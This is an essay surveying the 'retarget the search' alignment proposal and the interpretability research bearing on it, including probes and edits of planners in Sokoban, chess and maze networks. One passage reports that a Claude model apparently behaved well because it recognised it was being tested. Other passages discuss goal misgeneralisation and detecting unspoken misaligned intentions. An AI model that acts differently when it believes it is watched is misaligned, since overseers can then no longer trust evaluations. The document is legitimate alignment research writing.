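Wentworth's main claim is that retargeting the search removes the *inner alignment problem*, which is how to ensure that a trained system's goal is the one its designers trained it for. The problem arises because different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training. If every customer in the training town has a blue door, a robot that aims for blue doors earns as much reward as one that aims to deliver parcels. In another town, the first robot would take the parcels to strangers. *Outer alignment* is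 the separate problem of choosing a training goal people would be happy with, and Wentworth leaves it unsolved. He argues that other proposals tend to move the hard part of alignment from one black box to another, while retargeting eliminates one hard part completely.

That is true only if the search controls everything the robot does. If a habit of driving to blue doors survives elsewhere in the network, the robot still has the old problem.

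Wentworth thinks the right target may not exist as a single concept, so engineers would probably have to write it in the network's internal language. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". Engineers would probably also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, starting while it is only partly formed, so that the AI doesn't become misaligned before they intervene. He wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

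He adds that if either assumption fails, many other alignment proposals face serious problems too, and the AI may not be very dangerous, since dangerous intelligence may require a general search. The last point is weak, because Hamrick and colleagues' MuZero agents did nearly as well in most tasks without their search, so an agent can be very capable on habit alone.

### What counts as a search

Wentworth's follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), defines a general-purpose search as any process that takes a goal from a wide range of goals and returns a plan that does well on it. This definition is broader than the one many readers had assumed, in which "search" means guessing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones.

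For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store knows that her calendar is full and that there are shops everywhere, so she looks for a free hour first and then picks a shop near wherever she will be. Then she remembers that she is buying frozen food and moves the trip to the end of the day, when she is going home anyway. Most of her planning consists of finding the tightest constraint and solving smaller problems, rather than imagining hundreds of complete trips.

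The smaller problems are often of the same kind as the large one. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle also looks for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and it can use the same procedure with a different destination. A search that calls itself this way has to accept a new goal with each call. Wentworth thinks this makes retargetable searches likely to appear in trained networks. He also argues that training favours compact solutions, and one general search takes up less room than many special ones. Ruthenis adds in the comments that agents often face situations for which they can't have memorised a response.

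Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that training does not select for inner search, disputes the point about compactness. He says training favours small weights, which isn't the same as favouring a short description. He also notes that a network can benefit from a search that calls itself only if it can feed its results back into itself, which the standard transformer architecture doesn't do within a single step. But Wentworth's other arguments moved him substantially towards expecting searches of this kind.

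A broad definition of search makes an agent's search harder to find. Oliver Sourbut points out that Wentworth's definition seems to include a fixed formula for fitting a line to data, which returns the best answer without comparing alternatives. The forum post *Searching for Search* says that "we don't even know what 'search' is", and that the range of possible search algorithms is much larger than the usual examples suggest. An auditor who looks inside a network for a tree search like MuZero's could therefore miss a search that uses constraints to narrow down the options.

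### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks the systems people should worry about probably won't contain a retargetable search. His first reason is that the opposite view makes a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and he finds the arguments for it fairly weak. His second is the amount of computation that search requires. A network that can do $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans, and training strongly favours efficient methods, so most of the network's ability should come from *heuristics*, learned shortcuts that point towards good actions without comparing many plans.

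The network might still compare ten plans, or a million, and choose the best, but Shah says the outcome would then depend mostly on which plans it proposes. Suppose the retargeted robot still proposes routes as it did before, and only one in a thousand enters a back yard. If it compares ten proposals, there is about a 1% chance that any of them is useful for collecting crates, but if it compares ten thousand, it will almost certainly find one that is.

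Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be thinking only of guess-and-check, and mentioned A*, a standard method for finding routes. Shah answered that A* illustrates his point, because retargeting it means changing its heuristic as well as its goal.

### A worked example on a grid

A* gives each square it might visit a score,

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps taken to reach square $n$ and $h(n)$ is the heuristic, an estimate of how many steps remain. It always continues from the square with the lowest score. Suppose the search starts at (0,0) on an open grid that extends in all directions. Its goal is (4,0), and its heuristic is the grid distance to the goal, the number of squares across plus the number up or down.

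Now someone moves the goal to (0,4). If she changes only the goal test, the check that tells the search it has arrived, the heuristic still measures the distance to (4,0). These are the scores for a first step towards each goal:

| Square | Steps taken | Distance to old goal | Score with old heuristic | Distance to new goal | Score with new heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
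| (0,1) | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

With the old heuristic, the search heads for (4,0), where the goal test fails, and then spreads out. The new goal has a score of $4 + 8 = 12$, so the search examines all 53 squares with lower scores before it gets there. With the new heuristic, it examines four squares, including the start, and arrives at (0,4).

The search with the old heuristic eventually finds a shortest route. But if it had to stop after 50 squares, it would find no route, even with the correct goal and a perfect map. On a larger map, the difference would be much greater.

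### Whether heuristics can follow the goal

Wentworth answers that a search can generate its own heuristics by *relaxing* a problem, that is, ignoring some of its constraints. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest way out is a straight line, and you can use its length to estimate which squares to try first. Grid distance is the same type of heuristic, since it is the true distance when nothing is in the way. This method works for any start and goal, so a network that had learned it could produce a new heuristic as soon as its target changed.

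He also argues that heuristics usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with very little free time benefits from finding a time slot first, whether she is planning a holiday, a workout or a trip to the cinema.

These examples show that general heuristics are possible, but not that training produces them. In the grid example, the distance formula takes the goal as an input. A network trained only to reach (4,0) might instead have learned the values 3 for (1,0) and 5 for (0,1), and changing the goal wouldn't change either value. MuZero's policy prior is a learned heuristic like this, with no input for a different goal. Training an agent on many goals should help, because a heuristic that ignored the goal would then do badly.

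Mark Xu, another commenter, gives the chess program Stockfish as an example. Its search could in principle pursue a different goal, such as one about the number of its pawns. But its heuristics estimate whether a move is likely to win the game, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless for any other goal. Xu thinks new heuristics would probably require a completely separate learning process.

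He expects specialised methods to make a search many times faster, as a good algorithm does for sorting. Sorting ten cards by shuffling them until they happen to be in order takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while quicksort needs about 24 comparisons. A retargeted AI could therefore lose badly to AIs that nobody had retargeted. Another commenter replied that this matters only if competition is intense. If people can retarget all the relevant AIs, it may be enough for those AIs to pursue human values inefficiently.

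### Which search to change

Shah then distinguished two designs. In the first, the whole network is a single search with one permanent goal. He saw no reason why training wouldn't fill such a network with shortcuts specific to that goal. In the second, which Wentworth had in mind, the search is a subroutine and another part of the network sets its goal.

But a subroutine gets a new goal every time the network uses it. If a technician permanently sets its goal to finding crates, the robot can no longer use it to search for a way across the river, even though it may need to cross to reach the crates. If she changes the goal only once, the next call replaces it. Wentworth proposes retargeting only the "outermost call", the search that all the others serve. The robot would still look for river crossings, but only as a way to get to the crates.

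Shah accepted that a trained network could plausibly have this structure, and he saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail if it did. But he expected real systems to be more specialised and to rely less on search.

A technician would also have to avoid retargeting searches meant to find out what is true. For example, the robot may search through possible reasons why nobody answers the door. If she retargets that search towards the customer's satisfaction, the robot may conclude that the customer is in and delighted, and she would have changed its beliefs instead of its goal.

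Shah thought we could not retarget an adult human even if we could read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought we basically could, because people pursue all sorts of goals that others give them. For example, someone he knows has had to do jobs as varied as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Wentworth conceded that most people act mainly on stored habits, and that someone whose search had a fixed target would pursue it single-mindedly and be quite unlike a normal human.

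The argument resumed in the comments on Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). One commenter agrees that an edit could make a mathematician work on a problem for ten minutes, but doubts that it could give her a new purpose for life. The commenter imagines her alone on an island for 50 years, edited to keep working on one open problem in number theory. Sooner or later she would ask herself why she was doing this. Removing her ability to ask would probably ruin her as a mathematician, because she needs to ask open-ended questions to make progress. On this view, her values are spread across her habits, principles and interests, so there is no single place where an edit could overwrite them.

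Another commenter replies that people can imagine having different goals and plan for them nearly as well as for their own, and that an edit might start that process and keep it from ever stopping. After several hours of thought, the sceptic became somewhat more optimistic about retargeting a person towards a well-defined research problem, but still found the idea very difficult. Both accept that people can plan for other goals in the short term, but this is weak evidence for the proposal, which needs the new goal to last.

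Agents with a built-in planner avoid part of this dispute. Byrnes points out that the proposal also works when programmers write the search themselves, so nobody has to find it. The programmers could look for concepts in the world model and set each one's value by hand. LeWorldModel already lets its user change the goal by supplying a different picture. The remaining difficulties are in the learned parts. A MuZero with a new reward would still have its old prior, and a world model may lack what a new goal requires. Byrnes adds that a young AI may not yet have learned the concepts its designers want it to pursue, so they would have to keep it safe until it does.

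### Pointing at a concept that changes

Even a perfect search needs the right target. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth describes the *pointers problem*. Someone who plants a tree wants it to be healthy, and doesn't just want to believe that it is. But "the tree" is a concept in her model of the world, and there is no general method for connecting such a concept to the thing itself. An AI whose goal is a pattern in its own latent state has the same problem. If a technician points the robot's search at the pattern for "parcel delivered", the robot might satisfy it by arranging for its camera to see a parcel on a doorstep.

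The meaning of a concept can also change as the agent learns. Suppose that when the technician makes her edit, the robot has only left parcels on doorsteps. Its concept of a delivered parcel covers both "the parcel is at the address" and "the customer has the parcel", because the two have always gone together. Later it learns about thieves, lockers and neighbours who take in parcels, and these become two separate concepts. The edit doesn't determine which one the search should pursue. Further training could also change how the network encodes the concept, which is a problem for LeCun's fixed cost terms too.

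Wentworth says in his original post that the AI should be good at handling such shifts, because otherwise the target may stop making sense. The natural abstraction hypothesis offers some hope, since a concept that reflects the structure of the world should survive new knowledge better than an arbitrary one. A commenter on the 2025 update replies that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work. An AI with a different kind of mind may not find them natural, and even if it learned them, it might not apply them to new cases as people would.

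The target doesn't have to be exact. Let $U(x)$ be how good a plan $x$ really is, and let $\tilde U(x)$ be its score according to the AI's concept. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $x^*$ is the best plan and $\tilde x$ is the one with the highest score, then

$$U(\tilde x) \ge \tilde U(\tilde x) - \varepsilon \ge \tilde U(x^*) - \varepsilon \ge U(x^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

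If the best plan is worth 10 and the error is never more than 1, the chosen plan is worth at least 8. Wentworth uses this to argue that approximation is harmless as long as the error is small for every plan. But if the concept is badly wrong about even one unusual kind of plan, the guarantee fails, and a strong search is likely to find that kind of plan. A probe that is right on 99.9% of recorded trips doesn't provide this guarantee.

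### How far the tools exist

Wentworth doesn't think current editing methods are good enough. He considers the method that made a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and says such techniques change parts of the network that turn out to have several unrelated meanings. He blames this on researchers deciding in advance what the units of a network's concepts are, instead of discovering them. His 2023 plan is therefore to develop a theory of abstraction first, then look through an AI's concepts for a good target and point the search at it. He also acknowledges that general-purpose search may not be common in trained systems.

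In the 2025 update, retargeting is still the "median plan" among many possible ones, while research concentrates on abstraction. Wentworth reports some progress on the mathematics of which summaries of a physical system are natural. To retarget a network, an auditor also needs to know how the network represents those summaries. Wentworth describes that question as much more open and says he doesn't yet know what the next major step will be.

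Other researchers have stopped seeking complete explanations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why his team at Google DeepMind gave up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks and turned to problems it can test on current models. The team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, extra networks that try to split a model's internal activity into readable parts. These were good for coming up with explanations nobody had thought of. But when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, linear probes and simple steering worked better.

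One of Nanda's examples comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers measured how its internal activity differed between a prompt about being in a test and a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from the model's activity. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests. This is encouraging for the first step of Wentworth's plan, because it suggests that simple tools can find and change some concepts. However, the researchers changed what the model believed about its situation, and didn't find a search or give it a new goal.

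According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), most existing interpretability techniques also struggle with large models that act in complex environments and reason at length, which are the systems that matter most here.

Even tiny networks are hard to understand fully. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that the largest network his group at the Alignment Research Center more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The group put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters and failed to understand it completely. The technician doesn't have to explain every weight to retarget the search, but she has to know that it is the outermost one and that nothing else in the network is pursuing the old goal, which is close to a claim about the whole network.

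The technician could also find a search that isn't there. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Before trusting her result, the technician should at least check that her method doesn't find a search in an untrained network.

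Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change of direction on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work, and now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. The team wants to detect misaligned intentions that models don't put into words, and to trace the causes of unwanted behaviour. This work is becoming more necessary because newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

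Researchers have made progress in reading concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that translates a model's activity partway through its calculations into readable concepts. In their preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate results that the model used in its reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is much more optimistic about the field. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that earlier networks seemed tangled largely because of fixable design flaws. If he is right, finding the target concept should become much easier, but a technician would still have to work out which neurons together make up a search.

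Another reason Shah preferred other safety methods is that partial tools are more useful for them than for retargeting. In a debate between two AIs, for example, one could point out that the other's internal activity concerns making pathogens, and a human judge could act on that without knowing how either AI plans. The same fact wouldn't help a technician find the search and rewrite its goal.

A commenter on the original post suggests a compromise: if researchers could read a network's goal but not change it, they could restart training with different settings whenever the goal was wrong, perhaps long before training had finished. The tools would have to do less, but their mistakes would matter more with repeated attempts. Suppose nine training runs in ten produce a bad goal, and the tool approves every good goal but misses one bad goal in twenty. Of every 1,000 runs, 100 would pass with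 a good goal and 45 with a bad one, so about 31% of the approved networks would still have the wrong goal.

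## A planner found inside a Sokoban network

The retargeting proposal assumes that training can produce a search inside a network. The most detailed evidence for this comes from a small network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Nobody gave the network a model of the game or a search procedure, but researchers have found that it plans, and they have worked out from its weights how it does much of the planning.

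### The puzzle and the network

In the usual research version of Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, built the network from standard parts and called it a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The version that later researchers studied has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. A *channel* is one of a layer's 32 numbers taken across the whole board, so the network has 96 channels. All three layers run three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*. The network keeps its numbers between ticks and between moves, so it can continue an earlier calculation.

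The network learned by trial and error on 900,000 levels. It received a reward for putting boxes on targets and for finishing a level, and a small penalty for every step. After training, it solved 99% of new levels from the same source. An agent called I2A, which has a built-in model of its environment, solved 84%. Guez and colleagues also held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level to give the network more time to compute, and its results on a harder set of levels improved by about 5%.

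They took this as a sign of planning, but they judged the network only by its behaviour. A network that relied on many learned shortcuts might also benefit from extra time, so finding out whether this one planned required examining its internals.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that a planner for this game would track, for each square, the direction in which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The researchers trained linear probes to read these from the 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square. Each probe has only 160 weights, too few to compute a plan itself, yet it did far better than a probe given only the board. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares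 hardly helped, so the network stores its plan for a square at that square.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive ticks, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels the network began with a blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one. These are selected examples, but the researchers also held the player still for five steps in 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the probes got better at predicting what the player would later do.

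Plans also build up in related networks. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, used the same kind of probe on two Sokoban networks that run their layers only once per move. The four-layer network had a more complete plan at first, but the two-layer network caught up within a few moves and played almost equally well.

To test whether the plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels that offered the player a short and a long route, and another 200 that offered the same choice for a box. The network normally takes the short route. They steered it with the probes' weights, adding the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random weights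 of similar size.

| Layer edited | Player takes long route | Same, random weights | Box takes long route | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between sets of weights. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to send the player the other way. But edits using the probes' weights did much better in every case. In the researchers' examples, the plan decoded by the probes afterwards had usually changed to match the new behaviour.

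### Fifty moves ahead, and pacing

Those levels were simple and made by hand. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and tested it on a standard set of hard levels. Their probe for box movements correctly predicted at least 90% of moves 50 steps before they happened.

Changing the plan was harder on these levels. Editing the network to make it push a box in one particular wrong direction worked 49% of the time. The figure rose to 82% when the researchers tried all three wrong directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Many of the failed edits were for pushes that would obviously have ruined the level, which the network seems to avoid regardless of its plan. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually found a better plan and followed it.

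The probe for the player's own movements did much worse. It predicted them fairly well, scoring 72 out of 100 compared with 86 for the box probe, but editing the network with it changed the player's move as intended only 7% of the time. An auditor who looked only at the prediction scores would have thought both probes had found the plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles start within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least complete. At the start of a circle, the box probe scored 51, against 68 at comparable moments in other levels. During a circle, its score rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 otherwise. The obvious explanation is that the network circles to gain time to plan.

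Two experiments support the idea that the network walks in circles to gain time to compute. When the researchers gave the network six extra steps to compute at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than walking. As that penalty shrank, the networks stood still more, while the total time spent standing or circling stayed about the same. An overseer who saw only the player's movements might have attributed the circles to a fault in training.

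### How the network builds a route

A probe can show that a plan exists without showing where it comes from. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected every channel of the network and found that they could read much of the plan without a probe, from what they call *path channels*. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means the player will push a box right from there. Of the 96 channels, 20 hold future box movements, 10 hold the player's movements and 29 combine several directions.

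Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover later ones. The network needs both kinds because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the second push in a long-term channel until the first is over, then moves it to a short-term channel.

The network builds routes with *kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. A kernel of 3 by 3 weights computes a square's new value from the old values of that square and its eight neighbours. For the box-right channel, leaving out most of the network's detail, the calculation looks like this:

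$$r'(x) = \kappa\, r(x) + \alpha\, r(x-1) + \beta\, r(x+1) + e(x)$$

Here $r(x)$ is the channel's value at column $x$ of a row, and $r'(x)$ is its value one update later. The term with $\alpha$ extends a route forward. If the player will push a box right from column 3, the box arrives in column 4, and the player may push it right again from there. The term with $\beta$ extends a route backward, because a box that has to move right from column 4 may have come from column 3. The last term, $e(x)$, comes mostly from the image of the board. It starts routes at boxes and targets, and it is negative where a route has to stop, such as at a wall.

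Other kernels let a route turn by passing a value from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so routes tend to continue straight. The short-term channels for different directions also suppress one another at each square, leaving only the strongest, which Taufeeque and colleagues call a *winner-takes-all* mechanism.

### One route, step by step

Suppose a box is two rows above and two columns to the left of a target, with no walls in between. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down. The table shows the pushes in each route.

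| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | box: down or right | right | down |
| Row 2 | down | | down |
| Row 3 | right | right | target |

The image of the board first activates the box-down and box-right channels at the box's square. It also activates box-right just to the left of the target and box-down just above it, because one push from either square would put the box on the target. The kernels then extend "down" from row 1 to row 2 in column 1, and "right" backward from column 2 to column 1 in row 3. A box pushed down from row 2 arrives where the pushes to the right begin, so the two pieces form a complete route. The other route forms in the same way. The kernels would also extend "right" onto the target and beyond it, but a negative contribution at the target cancels this.

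Both routes are equally long, and the box's own square now has a high value for both "down" and "right". Taufeeque and colleagues followed one such level, in which both routes were visible by the second tick and the network had settled on one of them four ticks later. The down channel reinforces itself slightly more than the right channel, which is enough to break the tie. "Right" fades at the box's square, and the rest of that route fades with it. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active, so the choice depends on these connections.

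The network still has to turn the box's route into a move for the player. It copies "down" from the box's square to the square above, where the player has to stand to push. Separate channels extend a route from the player to that square, pick out the next step and pass it to the output. After the push, the new image shows the box in row 2, and this change cancels the "down" the network has just carried out.

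Now suppose a route to the right runs into a wall after two squares. With $\kappa = \beta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0$ in the simplified formula, each square's new value is the average of its own value and the value of the next square to the right. The two squares start at 0.8, and the wall stays at −1.

| Updates | First square | Second square | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −1 |
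| 2 | 0.35 | −0.55 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.775 | −1 |

After three updates the route is gone, and a weaker alternative at the first square can take over. So the same kernels that extend a route also erase it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a large level where the network explores a dead end, backs out and finds the right way. When they forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network didn't back out, and its final plan went through the wall. In a test on 512 levels, the same kind of edit stopped the neighbouring part of a plan from fading in 85% of cases for long-term channels, but only 49% for short-term ones. The researchers suggest that negative values in short-term channels have other uses too, such as choosing between directions.

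### A transition model, a search and a goal

The extension kernels act as a partial transition model, since they encode where a box ends up after a push and their negative values rule out impossible pushes. But they don't predict the whole board after a move, and they aren't in a separate module from the rest of the planner. Still, an auditor who took the label "model-free" literally would not have looked for them.

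Whether the network searches depends on the definition of search. It builds several partial routes, abandons some and chooses among the rest, which fits Wentworth's broad definition quite well. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't generate complete plans, score them and take the best. They had used a probe to look for a score for each plan and couldn't find one. Their later work suggests this is because the strength of a route in the path channels serves as its score.

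This strength is an odd score because it ignores the route's length. Every step reduces the reward, so a planner that had learned the reward exactly would value a short route more. The network normally chooses short routes, but only because they take fewer ticks to build and so are finished first. To show this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partial routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares from completion, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter needed two, it chose the shorter one.

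They conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and that its learned values differ harmlessly from the reward. The difference is harmless in ordinary levels, where the shorter route nearly always finishes first. But the network doesn't hold its goal in one place. The preference for putting boxes on targets comes partly from the weights that start routes at targets, and the preference for short routes comes from the speed of the kernels. An auditor would find no step penalty in the network, and no single part that she could edit to change the goal.

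### What is still unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels. To test how much the planning depends on the path channels, they erased the information that chosen channels carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the share by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels. So the path channels hold most of the plan, but the others contribute something.

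The researchers also don't know how the network decides when to switch between boxes. The player may push one box part of the way, turn to a second and then go back to the first, which saves walking. A tiny change, such as moving the player by one square, can also make the network choose a different plan for no good reason. An overseer who knows where each box will go therefore still doesn't know the order in which the player will move them.

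The explanation is good enough to repair one fault. On zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares, the original network fails because its representation of a route fades before the route is complete. Multiplying the weights that extend and maintain routes by 1.2 let the network solve such levels up to 25 by 25. A larger factor can trap the plan in a loop or make the activations change chaotically.

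The results don't depend on a single training run either. The researchers used an automatic method to search four more copies of the network and found path channels, extension kernels and winner-takes-all connections in all of them, although the last were less clear in some. But all five copies have the same design and play the same game. Each number in the network belongs to a square of the board, and a push only affects nearby squares. A network that plans trips across a town from camera images might not store its plans in a form as easy to draw as arrows on squares.

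The original analysis also took a lot of skilled work. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested how much of it AI agents could do. They gave a team of six agents the trained Sokoban network, without web access, and asked whether it forms internal plans and how these guide its behaviour. Du and Chung had divided Bush and colleagues' paper into 11 findings, and the agents recovered 8.3 of them on average. The agents did best on findings about what probes can detect and worse on those about edits and how the plan develops. They missed that the network searches from both ends. Bush and colleagues' paper had been public since 2025, so the agents' models may have seen it in training. But memory alone probably doesn't explain the result, because other systems built on some of the same models recovered only 6 to 19% of the findings.

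### Why Sokoban is a poor test of retargeting

To give this network a new goal, a technician would probably start with the eight channels that mostly mark the targets. If she wrote a false target into them at an empty square, the network might well push a box there. But that would show little, because the network's planner already handles targets in new places on every new level. Wentworth's proposal requires a planner that can work with different kinds of goal, not just different destinations.

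Sokoban offers few other kinds of goal. The board contains only walls, floor, boxes, targets and the player, and training always rewarded the same result. A technician could, for example, try to make the network collect all the boxes in one corner. But the network has had no reason to learn the concept of a collection of boxes, and its tendency to avoid pushes that ruin a level would work against her. Shah raises this worry about heuristics that serve only the old goal. If the attempt failed, she couldn't easily tell whether the network had no retargetable search or just no concept of the new goal.

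The edits that worked changed the route to a target or the next push, but not the destination. The network returned to a better plan once the edits stopped, which suggests that its goal had not changed. Researchers have tried to change the goals of other agents.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, plays chess by combining a tree search with a neural network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. It has 109 million weights, about 85 times as many as the Sokoban network, and chooses a move in a single pass. The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one didn't.

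In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies and the player moves again. If the network looks ahead, the square where the third move lands should affect its choice of the first. The researchers replaced the network's activity at one square at a time with its activity from a slightly altered position. Doing this at the third move's landing square typically reduced the network's confidence in the right first move by an amount equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. Nearly all other squares mattered far less. A probe also predicted the landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

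This is good evidence of look-ahead, but the Sokoban studies explain much more about how the planning works. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles likely to need look-ahead, followed only one line of play, and did not describe a complete algorithm. The chess network was also trained to imitate the results of tree searches that an earlier version had run, while the Sokoban network had no planner to copy.

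Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, filled one of these gaps. In puzzles with two good lines of play, disturbing the squares in one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh.

Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move, however. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the chess network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, it would have chosen the right move after an earlier layer, but its final choice was wrong. In 8,648 of these puzzles, the signs of look-ahead were much the same as in puzzles the network solved. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the 8,648, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

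The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safety was overriding the look-ahead. When they reduced the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats, it found the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles. An auditor who had read the look-ahead correctly would have mispredicted the original network's move in all of them. MuZero's policy prior can mislead her similarly, but she can compare that prior with the search result. In the chess network, the look-ahead and the preference that overrides it happen in the same pass through the same layers.

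## Attempts to change a trained agent's goal from inside

Two other experiments tried to change the agent's goal itself, unlike the edits to the Sokoban network. Both agents are model-free. One is a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze, and the other gathers materials and fights monsters in a game like Minecraft.

### A mouse that goes to the wrong place

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained. The network receives an image of a maze and moves a mouse one step at a time from the bottom left. In training, a piece of cheese was always in a 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes finds it and sometimes passes it and heads for the top right.

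This failure is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. The delivery robot that aims for blue doors has the same fault. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can have this fault even when its average reward in training is close to the highest possible. In theory, training the agent to minimise its largest shortfall from the best possible result, across all environments, prevents the fault. In grid-world experiments, existing methods for minimising this shortfall were more robust than the standard method of maximising average reward, though they didn't always find the policy the theory calls for.

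Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them. They predicted its choice with 82% accuracy from the distance between the cheese and the corner and the distance between the fork and the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The straight-line distance is an odd predictor, because the mouse can't walk through walls and only the number of steps should matter. They conclude that the mouse has at least two goals and that seeing cheese nearby helps trigger one of them.

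### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 channels whose high values followed the cheese around the maze. To test these channels, they replaced their values with those from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 cases. If it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%, so the channels seem to carry a little other information too. Replacing the values in 11 randomly chosen channels affected the mouse's moves less, and it hardly mattered whether the cheese was in the same place.

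They then changed a single number out of 32,768, setting one square of one channel to 5.5. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and calculated

$$P = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

for every square of the maze, where the $a_i$ are the $t$ moves on the shortest path to it. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities of making each correct move. In 13-by-13 mazes it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they hadn't found.

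These figures are per-move probabilities, not success rates. If every move on a ten-step path has a probability of 0.647, the chance of walking the whole path without a mistake is $0.647^{10}$, or about 1.3%. At 0.695, it is about 2.6%. The mouse's real chance of reaching the square is higher, because it can also make a mistake, turn back and still arrive.

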